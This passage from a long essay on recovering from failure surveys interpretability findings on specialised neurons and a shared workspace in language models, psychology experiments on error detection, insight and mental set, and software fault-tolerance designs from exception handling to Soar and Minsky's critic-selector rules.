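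The domains are open to question because Han and colleagues took them from neuroscience, but many of the 46 tasks have never been given to people in a brain scanner. The match between models and brains is most doubtful for formal reasoning. In people, the multiple-demand network responds to hard tasks of almost every kind, so its equivalent in a model should matter for physical and social reasoning too. But disabling the formal-reasoning neurons lowered the models' scores on tasks in other domains by only about three points. These neurons seem to be more specialized for arithmetic, logic and code. If the models have an equivalent of the multiple-demand network, it may be among the mechanisms that attribution patching misses.

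### A shared workspace

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that Anthropic's Claude models have a workspace that many processes share. They started from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and a small amount of information at a time enters a workspace where all of them can use it. A blackboard system shares information among its programs in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues test only how Claude's processes share information, and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

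The researchers looked for patterns of activity that, on average across a thousand texts, make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They call the space of these patterns the J-space. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but some kinds of reasoning depend on it. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, its J-space contains "spider", although that word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

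If the J-space is a shared workspace, different processes should be able to use the same item in it. Replacing "France" with "China" there changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements produced the expected answer 76 times, and 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. This is good evidence that some representations are shared, but others may not be.

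Some abilities don't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, still wrote in fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest patterns from the J-space could reduce accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, while hardly affecting simple tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

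The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* objects that the J-space measures little more than what a model is disposed to report. The researchers chose the patterns for their influence on later words, so it isn't surprising that later layers use them. This is a reasonable objection to treating the J-space as evidence of consciousness, but it doesn't explain why a pattern chosen for its link to the word "ant" makes the model answer "6".

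Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, are more favourable, though they helped develop the theory and so have a stake in it. They expect the brain's workspace to depend on particular nerve cells with long connections, but point out that the J-space's patterns are spread across the same units that do everything else. Researchers can suppress these patterns, but they can't cut out the J-space as a surgeon cut out Molaison's hippocampus.

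A model could have both specialised neurons and a shared workspace, but nobody has yet shown both in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules. They also don't know what determines which information enters the J-space.

### One rule, many parts

Nobody designed these divisions into the models, so they support the idea that one learning principle can build many mechanisms. The six models that Han and colleagues studied had further training after learning to predict text, so their specialised neurons might depend on both stages. But Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a model trained only to predict text.

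Han and colleagues conclude more broadly that separate parts may be a good way to be intelligent, just as the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds suggests that wings are a good way to fly. A brain can save energy by using only a few of its neurons for each task, but nothing in a language model's training rewards it for doing so. They suggest that models specialise because separate groups of neurons stop what a model learns about one subject from overwriting what it knows about another.

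That is plausible, but language models are less independent of brains than birds are of bats. They learn from text that people wrote, and people tend to write about sums, friendships and falling objects in different places. The models may have separate parts because the text they learn from is already divided by subject.

These findings support Minsky's account of what a finished mind contains, although his supporters never specified how selective the damage would have to be. They don't count against the view of people such as Byrnes and Sutton, who expect general learning methods to produce most of a mind's complexity. They also don't show whether predicting text is enough to produce everything that human-level intelligence requires, including continual learning.

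## How people recover when a line of thought fails

Minsky's claim that people are resourceful because they can switch methods is partly about human psychology, so experiments can test it. We can divide recovery into four stages. The woman at the door had to notice that her key wasn't turning, work out why, try something different, and check whether it had worked. If one ability handled all four stages, people who were bad at one should be bad at the rest, and a brain injury that impaired one should impair them all. Most of the experiments use small puzzles so that everyone starts with much the same information (the games in ARC-AGI-3 have the same advantage).

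### Noticing an error

In the early 1990s, Michael Falkenstein's group in Germany and William Gehring's in the United States recorded electrical activity from people's scalps during quick, easy tasks. In one, people saw a row of letters such as HHSHH and pressed a button for the middle letter. When the surrounding letters led them to press the wrong button, a negative voltage appeared over the front and middle of the head and peaked within about a tenth of a second of the press. This signal, the error-related negativity, probably comes mainly from the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. It appears before anyone tells the person about the mistake, so the brain must be comparing the response with the right one, or detecting a conflict between the two.

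The early brain signal can appear even when people don't notice their error. In 2001 Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues asked people to look away from a flash at the side of a screen. People often glanced at the flash first without realising it. The early signal was about as large after these errors as after the ones people noticed, but a later, positive signal was larger when they noticed. Some other studies have found that awareness affects the early signal too.

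In a 2010 study of skilled typists, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had a computer secretly correct some mistakes on the screen and insert others that the typists hadn't made. The typists tended to take credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted mistakes, but their fingers slowed down only after mistakes they had made themselves. This suggests that typists detect errors in at least two ways, by monitoring their fingers and by relying on the screen.

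Patrick Rabbitt reported in 1966 that people respond more slowly just after a mistake. This slowing is at least partly a reaction to something unexpected, so caution alone can't explain it. In 2009, Wim Notebaert and colleagues made a task so hard that errors were more common than correct answers, and people slowed down after correct answers. Slowing down may give people more time to think, but they still have to work out what went wrong.

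### Finding the cause

Suppose a girl works out 52 − 17 by taking the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. She gets 45, and will get 45 again if she repeats the calculation. If she adds 17 to 45, she gets 62 and can see that something is wrong, but the mistake could be in the subtraction, in the addition, or in her idea of how subtraction works. In the late 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many children's wrong answers come from consistently following faulty rules like hers. A teacher can often work out the rule by comparing several wrong answers, such as this girl's 45 for 52 − 17 and 44 for 64 − 28.

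In *Thinking*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) argues that it helps to know what kind of obstacle you face, and proposes "Critics" that each recognise one kind. But a person at an impasse may have no faulty step to find, because they have followed sensible rules and run out of useful things to try.

### The board with two missing corners

A checkerboard has 64 squares, and removing two diagonally opposite corners leaves 62. If each domino covers two neighbouring squares, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining squares?

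The numbers seem right, so most people start placing dominoes. Every attempt leaves some squares uncovered. People assume they have misplaced a domino and try again, but there are far too many arrangements to try them all. In a well-known 1990 study of the problem, Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon described a chemical engineering student who spent 18 hours on it and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it.

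The solution is to count colours:

1. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white square.
2. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 squares of each colour.
3. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.
4. No arrangement of dominoes can cover it.

A solver can find this argument by comparing her failures. Whenever she places 30 dominoes, the two squares left over have the same colour. *The Key Idea*, a UT Austin teaching page that uses this problem, calls things that stay the same while we work "invariants". Kaplan and Simon thought looking for invariants was a good way to find a new description of a problem. They also gave some people a blank board and others a board with the words "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares. People solved the bread-and-butter version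 much faster, presumably because it is hard to overlook that those squares come in pairs.

According to Kaplan and Simon, the solver keeps searching but switches from looking for a place to put the next domino to looking for a better description of the board. *What makes an insight problem?* mentions an argument that insight must be a special process, because theories that explain other kinds of problem solving had made so little progress with it. The paper cites Kaplan and Simon's work as an exception to that lack of progress.

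People still have to check a new idea, however certain they feel. One check here is to try the argument on a two-by-two board. Removing two opposite corners leaves two squares of the same colour that touch only at a point, so a domino can't cover them. Another check is to make sure the argument doesn't rule out covering a complete chessboard. It doesn't, because a complete chessboard has 32 squares of each colour. In 2016 Carola Salvi and colleagues found that sudden solutions to several kinds of puzzle were right more often than solutions people reached step by step, but some of the sudden ones were wrong.

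Knowledge also helps. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019) report in *When the solution is on the doorstep* that chess experts did better on the checkerboard problem but had less of an "Aha!" experience. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* adds that chess players had no advantage on an eight-coin puzzle, so their success seems to come from familiarity with chessboards rather than a general talent for reframing.

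### Matchsticks, keys and axes

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed two ways people reframe problems. In constraint relaxation, they drop an assumption about what counts as a solution. For example, we usually assume that we mustn't damage a door when we open it. In an emergency, we may drop that assumption and look for an axe instead of a key. In chunk decomposition, people break a familiar pattern into parts they don't normally notice.

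*Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) tested both ideas with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. Twenty students had five minutes per problem to make the equation true by moving one stick. They then worked on a second set with different equations of the same types.

| Example | Solution | What the solver has to realise | Median time, first set (seconds) | Median time, second set (seconds) |
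|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numbers can change | 40 | 33 |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | An X can become a V | 140 | 42 |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A plus sign can change too | 155 | 38 |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | An equation can have two equals signs | 300 | 10 |

The 300 seconds in the last row is the time limit, so at least half the students failed to solve that problem. In ordinary arithmetic we can't change a number arbitrarily, but every solution except the last does so. The last two change the plus sign, and the last produces an equation that doesn't calculate anything. Knoblich and colleagues had predicted that people would find it harder to drop an assumption about the whole equation than one about a single number. A second experiment with 38 people gave the same order of difficulty for these three types.

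The problem with the X separates the two ideas because students had to drop the same assumption as in the first problem, but took over three times as long. Having to break up the X therefore adds its own difficulty, since half an X has no meaning, unlike the V and two I's that we easily see in VII. This is good evidence for two sources of difficulty but not for two mechanisms, because a single process that tries familiar readings first would also be slowed by both.

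Knoblich and colleagues say students improved in the second set because once people have dropped an assumption, it stays dropped. But they told students the answer whenever time ran out. In the second set, the last type of problem was IV = IV + IV, so students could have solved it by remembering the trick.

Knoblich and colleagues see both kinds of change as responses to repeated failure, but don't claim that people make them deliberately. A rival theory is that people track their progress and look for something new when their usual moves won't get them to the goal in time. *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* found some support for both theories but concluded that changes in representation predicted performance better. Both could be true, because the progress theory is mainly about when people abandon a method, and the representation theory is mainly about what they do next. However,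 *Problem solving stages in the five square problem* describes the view that people can't tell how close they are to solving puzzles like these. If so, their sense of progress is a poor guide to when they should reframe the problem.

### Can insight happen without a special mechanism?

*AHA!* (Kaplan, 1988) describes a small computer model of another classic puzzle. The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to attach the candle to a wall. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and use it as a shelf. Duncker's groups were tiny. Everyone solved the problem when the tacks lay beside the box, but only three of seven people (42.9%) did when the tacks were inside it, so that the box looked like mere packaging. Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg later showed people a picture of the full box. When every item was labelled, including the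 box, 95% used the box in their first solution, compared with 65% when nothing was labelled.

Kaplan's model is a network of units that stand for objects, their uses and possible actions. Related units strengthen one another and most rivals weaken one another until the network settles. The strongest action is the model's next idea. If it doesn't solve the problem, Kaplan suppresses it and lets the network settle again. The model found a solution with its fourth idea when the box and the tacks were separate items, and with its tenth when "box of tacks" was a single item.

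The model has no separate part for insight, so sudden reframing doesn't have to come from a special ingredient. But Kaplan put both ways of seeing the box into the network and decided which ideas had failed, so the model only had to switch between descriptions it already had. Kaplan and Simon's solvers had to find a new description and notice their own failures.

### Several strategies at once

People don't always need a new description, because they may already know another method. Robert Siegler found that young children use several methods of addition during the same period. To work out 3 + 9, a child may remember the answer, count up from nine, count everything from one on her fingers, or guess. Most of the children in his studies used at least three methods. In a study Siegler published with Jeff Shrager in 1984, children given the same problem twice used a different method the second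 time in about a third of cases.

Siegler and Shrager also proposed a simple account of how children choose a method. A child first tries to remember the answer. If one answer comes to mind strongly enough, she gives it, and otherwise she counts. She therefore uses the quick method on easy problems and the slow one on hard problems without ever comparing the two. This partly explains how a mind can choose between methods, at least when there are few of them and a weak memory is a good sign that recall will fail.

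In a 1989 study, Siegler and Eric Jenkins followed eight four- and five-year-olds for 11 weeks to see how they discovered that they could add by counting up from the larger number. Seven made the discovery, often on problems they could already solve, when they had no failure to recover from. They seldom used the new method at first, but used it more after Siegler and Jenkins gave them problems such as 2 + 21, where counting from one is slow and error-prone. Minsky's emphasis on getting stuck leaves out this kind of discovery, though the harder problems did help the children see what their new method was good for.

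### When the old method still works

Having a better method available doesn't mean that people will use it. Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with problems about measuring water. In the one that The Boar (2015) describes, you have jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and need exactly 100. You fill the largest jar, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several problems of this kind, people got jars of 23, 49 and 3 and had to measure 20. The method they had practised works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is much easier. Over 80% of people missed the shorter method on problems like this, according to *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008). Luchins then gave them a problem that only the shorter method could solve, such as measuring 25 with jars of 28, 76 and 3. Of those who had practised the long method,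 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who hadn't.

A warning can help. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), named after the German term for this kind of mental set, reports that more than half of Luchins's subjects found the shorter method when he told them "Don't be blind." But in a 1950 paper (opening reprinted by Psychology Software Tools), Luchins and Edith Luchins described most of their attempts to prevent or weaken the habit as "quite ineffective". *Einstellung defused* reports that working with real jars at a sink weakened the habit, compared with only reading the problems.

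Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, varied how much practice 81 students got with the long method. The students solved two problems that allowed either method, then one that required the short method, then two more that allowed either.

| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
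| Used the short method on both of the first two (%) | 76 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Solved the problem that required it (%) | 95 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 43 |
| Used it on both of the last two (%) | 95 | 89 | 73 | 60 | 38 | 29 |

The groups were small, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but the overall pattern is clear. After ten practice problems, no one used the short method on both of the first two problems, yet everyone found it when the long method failed, and most then went on using it. Before that, they had been getting the right answer, so nothing had told them to look for a better method. Recovery usually starts with noticing an error, and an inefficient method that works doesn't produce one. After 40 practice problems, even failure often wasn't enough. (Luchins's subjects were much less flexible than these students after similar amounts of practice, and it isn't clear why.)

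Experts have the same trouble in their own field. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong chess players positions with two solutions. In one position, according to Scientific American, the players could force checkmate with a famous five-move sequence called smothered mate or a less familiar three-move one. They tended to see the famous sequence and miss the shorter one. When the researchers changed the position so that smothered mate no longer worked, the players found the other solution. The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. The best players resisted it more often, which gives Minsky some support, because more knowledge seems to make experts more flexible, at least in their own subject.

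*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a later experiment that tracked chess experts' eyes after they had found the familiar solution. The players said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the first. A person can therefore intend to change methods and still fail, because the old idea affects what she notices.

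The effect is weaker when the familiar idea is clearly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices on positions that seemed to allow a familiar checkmate but didn't. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually shifted their gaze to other parts of the board.

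### When people can't stop

Some people repeat a response even after clear feedback that it no longer works, which psychologists call perseveration. The standard test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which uses cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The person has to match each card to one of four others and hears only "right" or "wrong". She might work out that the rule is to match by colour. After ten correct matches in a row, the tester changes the rule to shape without telling her.

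In 1963 Brenda Milner reported that, among people who had brain tissue removed to treat epilepsy, those with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes made many more perseverative errors than those with damage elsewhere. Some of them could say that they were getting cards wrong but went on making the same mistake, so their problem wasn't just a failure to notice errors. However, a 1991 study by Steven Anderson and colleagues found no significant difference between patients with frontal damage and those with damage elsewhere. A low score on the card-sorting test therefore isn't a reliable sign of frontal damage, probably because the test also requires people to remember recent cards, work out rules and pay attention.

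Three-year-olds can also know the right rule without following it. After sorting cards by colour, many keep sorting by colour when an adult asks them to sort by shape, though they can say where the cards should go in the shape game. Crooks and McNeil mention an experiment in which more practice with the first rule didn't make children any more likely to stick with it. Practice had a large effect on the water jar problems, so the two kinds of inflexibility may have different causes.

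The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a different sort of failure in *Descartes' Error* (1994). His patient Elliot had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and card sorting. At work, however, he could spend a whole day reading one of the documents he was supposed to sort, or deciding whether to sort them by date, size or subject. He also showed almost no emotion. In many hours of conversation, Damasio never saw him sad, impatient or frustrated.

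Damasio suggested that Elliot decided badly partly because he felt so little, and that without feelings about the options, he had no good way to choose between them. Minsky suggests the opposite order in *Thinking*. He thinks of emotions as large changes in how we think, which Critics set off when we are in trouble. If the operation had damaged Elliot's Critics or their connections, he wouldn't have noticed that he'd been reading for too long, and the changes we recognise as impatience wouldn't have happened. On this reading, Elliot showed little emotion because he had lost part of what controlled his thinking.

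Both readings fit what Damasio saw, and they may not be very different. If impatience normally makes people put a document down, losing the impatience is much the same as losing the Critic. The readings differ more clearly on what would have helped Elliot. If he had lost only the signal to stop, a colleague who told him every ten minutes to move on should have solved most of his problem. If he couldn't value the options, he would have stopped reading when told but still not known what to do next. The second possibility fits better with Damasio's observation that Elliot, in the laboratory, could think of plenty of ways to handle a social situation but said afterwards that he still wouldn't know what to do. A single patient can't settle this, though, and the surgery may have damaged more than one mechanism.

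### One capacity or several?

In 2000 Akira Miyake and colleagues tested whether mental control is a single ability. They gave 137 students nine tasks, three for each of three suspected abilities:

- **Shifting** means changing between tasks, such as adding 3 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next.
- **Updating** means replacing old information in memory, such as keeping track of the last four letters in a list.
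- **Inhibition** means stopping an automatic response, such as reading the word "red" when you should be naming its blue ink.

They then estimated how strongly the three abilities correlated after removing measurement error from the individual tasks, much as Spearman had tried to do. The correlations should have been close to 1 if all nine tasks measured one ability, and close to 0 if the three abilities were unrelated. They were 0.42 for shifting and inhibition, 0.56 for shifting and updating, and 0.63 for updating and inhibition, so each pair shared about 18% to 40% of its variance. People who were better at shifting also made fewer perseverative errors on the Wisconsin test.

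Miyake and Naomi Friedman later found that they could describe such results better with one factor common to all the tasks, two more for updating and shifting, and none specific to inhibition. In 2018 Justin Karr and colleagues re-analysed data from dozens of samples and found that no single model fitted consistently. One factor was often enough for children, while adults' results more often required a common factor plus some specific ones. Many of the samples were too small to support the published models. In the same year, Alodie Rey-Mermet and colleagues found that different tests of inhibition hardly correlated, so inhibition may not be a single ability.

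The common factor is the best candidate for a single capacity behind recovery. Friedman and Miyake think it reflects how well people keep a goal in mind and use it to guide what they do. The woman at the door needed that, or she might have given up on getting in when the key wouldn't turn. But in these tasks, people are told the rules and usually when to switch between them. The tasks leave out most of what was hard about the checkerboard, where people had to see that no amount of rearranging would help and then find a new way to describe the squares.

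If recovery were mostly one skill, we might also expect people to have general strategies for getting unstuck in any subject. Newell and Simon spent decades looking for general problem-solving strategies, but Ohlsson (2012) argues in *The Problems with Problem Solving* that their search failed. The other evidence also favours several abilities over one. Typists' fingers reacted to mistakes that the typists didn't report, some of Milner's patients noticed errors without correcting them, and Elliot could switch rules in a test but couldn't manage a morning's work. None of these findings is decisive on its own, and a double dissociation would require patients with the opposite problem to Elliot's.

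Keeping a goal in mind can even make recovery harder. When Kaplan kept his model's goal of attaching the candle fully active throughout, the model returned to an idea it had already rejected and took five attempts instead of four. The woman at the door needed to remember that she wanted to get inside, but give up the narrower goal of making her key turn.

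## Why conventional programs halt, and designs that let them recover

The script for the electronic lock has instructions but no goals, so it can't give up one goal and keep another. If the lock returns an error, what the script does next depends on whether a programmer has written a handler, which is code that runs when that kind of error occurs.

### An error with no handler

Programmers divide most programs into functions, pieces of code that can call one another. Suppose a function named ComeHome calls EnterFlat, which calls Unlock. If the lock's battery is dead, the error travels up this chain in most modern languages:

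1. Unlock can't finish its job, so it raises an exception, a signal that normal execution can't continue.
2. Unlock has no handler for this exception, so the computer abandons the rest of Unlock and passes the exception to EnterFlat.
3. EnterFlat has no handler either, so the computer abandons it too and passes the exception to ComeHome.
4. ComeHome has no handler, and no other function called it, so the program stops with an error message.

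A handler in ComeHome would have prevented the crash, but it might not have got anyone indoors. By the time such a handler runs, the computer has discarded Unlock's unfinished work, and a general handler often lacks the information needed to identify a fix. Many just record the error and display an apology.

Engineers often want a program to stop when it can't get a value it needs, because somebody will notice a crash, even though it's annoying. A program that carries on must use some other value. If a hospital's software can't read a patient's weight and uses the previous patient's instead, it will calculate a dose that looks normal and may be dangerous.

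A program that stops does the least harm when it leaves nothing half finished. *A Simple C++ Framework for Automatic Error Recovery* (1990) recommends leaving its data in either the initial state or the goal state. A text editor can do this by changing a copy of a file and replacing the original only at the end. If the editor crashes before then, the original file is still intact.

In some systems, though, stopping can do more harm than continuing after an error. In June 1996, a guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket was running a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off. It tried to store a number too large for the space available, and the programmers had written no handler for that error. The designers had assumed that an exception would mean broken hardware, so they had the computer shut down and let a backup take over. But the backup ran the same program and had already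 shut down for the same reason, and the rocket was destroyed about 40 seconds after launch.

### Instructions without reasons

In *Common Sense*, another draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) blames such failures on how people write programs. Programmers usually specify what a computer should do but not which goal this serves, so the program can't check whether it achieved the goal or look for another way to achieve it. The Ariane software didn't link the calculation to its purpose, so it couldn't detect that the rocket no longer needed the result. Similarly, the lock script doesn't link the unlock signal to getting inside, so it can't identify the back door as more relevant than the hall light.

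Minsky thinks knowledge in general is of little use without such reasons. One of his examples is that people usually go indoors when it rains, because they don't like getting wet. Someone who knows the reason can work out that an umbrella or a bus shelter would also keep them dry.

He also defines a goal without using words like "want". A system has a goal if it has a description of a future situation, several methods that may reduce the difference between it and the present one, and a process that keeps applying them. A baby's temperature control fits this definition, since a hot baby may sweat, pant or stretch out, and a cold one may shiver or curl up. Goals of this kind need no special ingredient, but something has to supply the methods. Evolution did so for the baby, and in most of the designs below a programmer does so for the program.

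### A test and a second method

In the early 1970s, Brian Randell and his colleagues at Newcastle designed the recovery block, which gives a program an alternative method for the same job. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, aimed it at mistakes that remain in a program's design, as well as at occasional hardware faults. *Backward error recovery* describes the sequence:

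1. The system saves the original value of any outside variable that the block changes.
2. It runs the main method.
3. It applies an acceptance test to the result, and leaves the block if the result passes.
4. If the result fails, or the method can't finish, the system restores the saved values and runs the next method.
5. If no methods are left, it reports an error.

Suppose the job is to sort the list 3, 1, 2, and a fast new method returns 1, 3, 2. The test checks that no number is smaller than the one before it, so this result fails. The system restores the original list and runs an older, slower method, which returns 1, 2, 3.

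This test would also have accepted 1, 2, with the 3 missing. Checking that the total hasn't changed would catch that mistake, but not all others. A recovery block responds only to errors its test detects, and it never looks for their cause. Shrivastava and Akinpelu, in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks*, point out that if the backup method gives only a rough answer, the test must be loose enough to accept it, so the test may also accept a poor result from the main method. They suggest adding a stricter test inside the main method.

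Restoring the saved values can also be impossible. Johnson, in *Software Design Techniques*, asks what happens if the failed code has already affected equipment under its control. A computer can easily restore a number in its memory, but it may not be able to undo a physical change. If the woman at the door had forced her key until it snapped, for example, she couldn't have tried a second method on an undamaged lock.

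### Do three methods fail less often than one?

Suppose three methods each fail on 10% of problems. If the failures are independent, all three will fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of them, or 0.1%. With a perfect acceptance test, a program that tried them in turn would solve the other 99.9%.

Engineers who can't write a good acceptance test may use N-version programming instead. Separate teams write versions of the same program, and the computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. Avižienis notes that a vote works for any job, while an acceptance test has to be written for a specific one. But voting needs most of the versions to be right, and in the example above, two or more of the three would fail on 2.8% of problems.

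Both figures assume independence. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 versions of a program written separately from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile to intercept an attack. Each version ran on a million test cases.

Even the least reliable version failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 130 would be expected if the failures were independent. The engineer Jack Ganssle adds that many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. That is the worst case for voting, because identical wrong answers can outvote the correct one.

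Methods can fail on the same problems even if their programmers didn't copy one another. Suppose a fifth of all problems are hard, and each of three methods fails independently on half the hard ones and on none of the easy ones. Each method still fails on 10% of problems overall, but all three fail together on 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% that the simple calculation gives. That is still a quarter of the failure rate of a single method.

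Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. An experiment on one program can't show how strongly failures are linked in general. But in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at all when a system has to be extremely reliable. A failure rate of one in a billion hours, for instance, means one failure in over 100,000 years of running.

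The same problem affects Minsky's claim that people are resourceful because they have many methods. Most of our ways to judge a cup's distance rely on sight, so they fail together in the dark, but we can still remember where we put it. A mind therefore gains most from methods that fail for different reasons, and the number of methods it has is a poor measure of its resourcefulness.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting again with writing many versions of the same program, now that language models write code cheaply. If the versions all come from similar models, there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently.

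### Turning an obstacle into another goal

A recovery block needs a complete alternative method in advance. The General Problem Solver, or GPS, can sometimes assemble one by reducing differences step by step, which is called means-ends analysis. Newell and Simon illustrated it with a father who needs to take his son to nursery school:

1. The difference between the present situation and the goal is one of distance.
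2. Driving reduces distance, so he decides to drive.
3. Driving requires a working car, but his battery is dead.
4. He now has a subgoal, which is to get a working battery.
5. A repair shop has batteries, so he needs to tell the shop that he wants one, and a telephone reduces that difference.

A dead battery halts the lock script, but GPS treats it as another problem to solve in the same way. If a step makes the situation worse, GPS goes back and tries a different method.

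By 1969 researchers had used GPS on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about measuring water with jugs. But a person had to describe each task to the program, list the differences that mattered, rank them by importance, and specify which actions might reduce them. GPS couldn't use a difference that wasn't on the list. Minsky also points out that it couldn't plan several steps ahead, so it could get stuck short of the goal when no single step seemed to bring it closer.

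Newell, Shaw and Simon did consider how such a program might improve itself. Singh's MIT doctoral thesis, *EM-ONE* (2005), describes their idea of a second GPS that would revise the first one's methods so that they interfered less with one another. Minsky thought the three should have kept working on GPS, and found it strange that nobody developed it further.

### Soar's four kinds of impasse

Newell later developed Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Some of Soar's rules propose actions, and others express preferences among them. When these rules don't produce a clear choice, Soar has reached an impasse, and it recognises four kinds:

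| Impasse | What has happened | How it might arise at a locked door |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | No rule applies | Every key has failed, and the rules mention only keys |
| Tie | Several actions are possible, with nothing to choose between them | Trying the back door and phoning the flatmate seem equally good |
| Conflict | The preferences contradict each other | One rule prefers the back door because it is near, and another prefers the phone because it is dark outside |
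| Constraint failure | The requirements can't all be met | One rule requires waiting for the flatmate, and another forbids waiting because it is freezing |

When Soar reaches an impasse, it automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it. Soar applies all its knowledge to the subgoal, as it does to any other problem. In a tie, for example, it might work out what each action would lead to and compare the results. Soar can reach another impasse while working on a subgoal, in which case it creates another subgoal.

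When Soar resolves an impasse, it learns by combining the rules that contributed to the result into a new rule, a process called chunking. The next time the same situation arises, the new rule applies at once and there is no impasse.

Singh objects that Soar's impasses reflect only how its rules matched, and that many different mistakes could lead to the same impasse. Soar has no special way to represent those mistakes. A program can also get stuck without reaching an impasse. Suppose one rule proposes turning the key left whenever the last turn was to the right, and another proposes turning it right whenever the last turn was to the left. There is always one clear choice, so no impasse occurs and the program could turn the key back and forth indefinitely. A programmer could add a rule to detect this loop, but that rule wouldn't detect other kinds of loop.

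Soar has nevertheless supported some impressive programs. In a 1997 military exercise, a Soar system named TacAir-Soar flew about 700 simulated missions and could change its plans when the situation changed. Its knowledge consisted of more than 5,000 rules, based on what expert pilots told its developers.

### Note, assess, guide

Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis wanted programs to detect trouble of kinds that no rule specifically describes. Their metacognitive loop, from the mid-2000s, adds a supervisor to an existing program. The supervisor keeps a record of what should normally happen and works in three steps:

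1. **Note** any difference between what the program expected and what happened.
2. **Assess** how serious the difference is and what might have caused it.
3. **Guide** the program towards a response, such as trying again, relearning something, asking for help, or ignoring the problem.

Suppose a program that moves around a grid has learned by trial and error that one corner gives a reward and another a penalty. If someone then swaps them, the program keeps going to what is now the wrong corner. It may take a very long time to unlearn this, because each bad result changes its estimates only slightly. A supervisor can detect that the expected rewards have stopped and classify this as a major change. It can then make the program explore more, or discard what it learned and start again.

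In experiments of this kind, Anderson, Perlis and their colleagues found that learners with a supervisor recovered better from large changes. After a small change, starting again can do more harm than good, so assessing the change matters as much as detecting it. *Reflective Reasoning*, a dissertation that Perlis supervised, also reports advantages for a learner that reflects on its own learning.

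The loop is more general than a list of specific errors, since "the reward is lower than usual" covers many causes its designers never thought of. But the designers still had to decide which expectations to monitor and which responses to provide. Discarding the old estimates works in the grid because exploring there is easy and safe, but it would be dangerous in a program that controls an aircraft.

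### Minsky's rules for getting unstuck

Minsky's critic-selector model resembles the metacognitive loop but has many more specialised parts. When a critic in the model recognises an obstacle, a selector turns on a way of thinking suited to that obstacle. Minsky gives five sample rules, which we can try on a new version of the locked-door example. This time the woman has the right key, but it won't turn, and the back door has no lock on the outside.

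- **If the problem seems familiar, use an analogy.** The lock froze last winter, and she freed it by warming the key. She tries this again and it doesn't work.
- **If it seems unfamiliar, describe it differently.** She has been treating this as a problem about a lock. If it is a problem about getting in, the open kitchen window upstairs becomes relevant.
- **If it is still too difficult, divide it into parts.** She has to reach the window, push it further open, and climb through.
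- **If it is too complex, replace it with a simpler problem.** She ignores the height and imagines the window at ground level. It would then be easy to climb in, so all she lacks is a way up.
- **If nothing else works, ask for help.** Her neighbour has a ladder.

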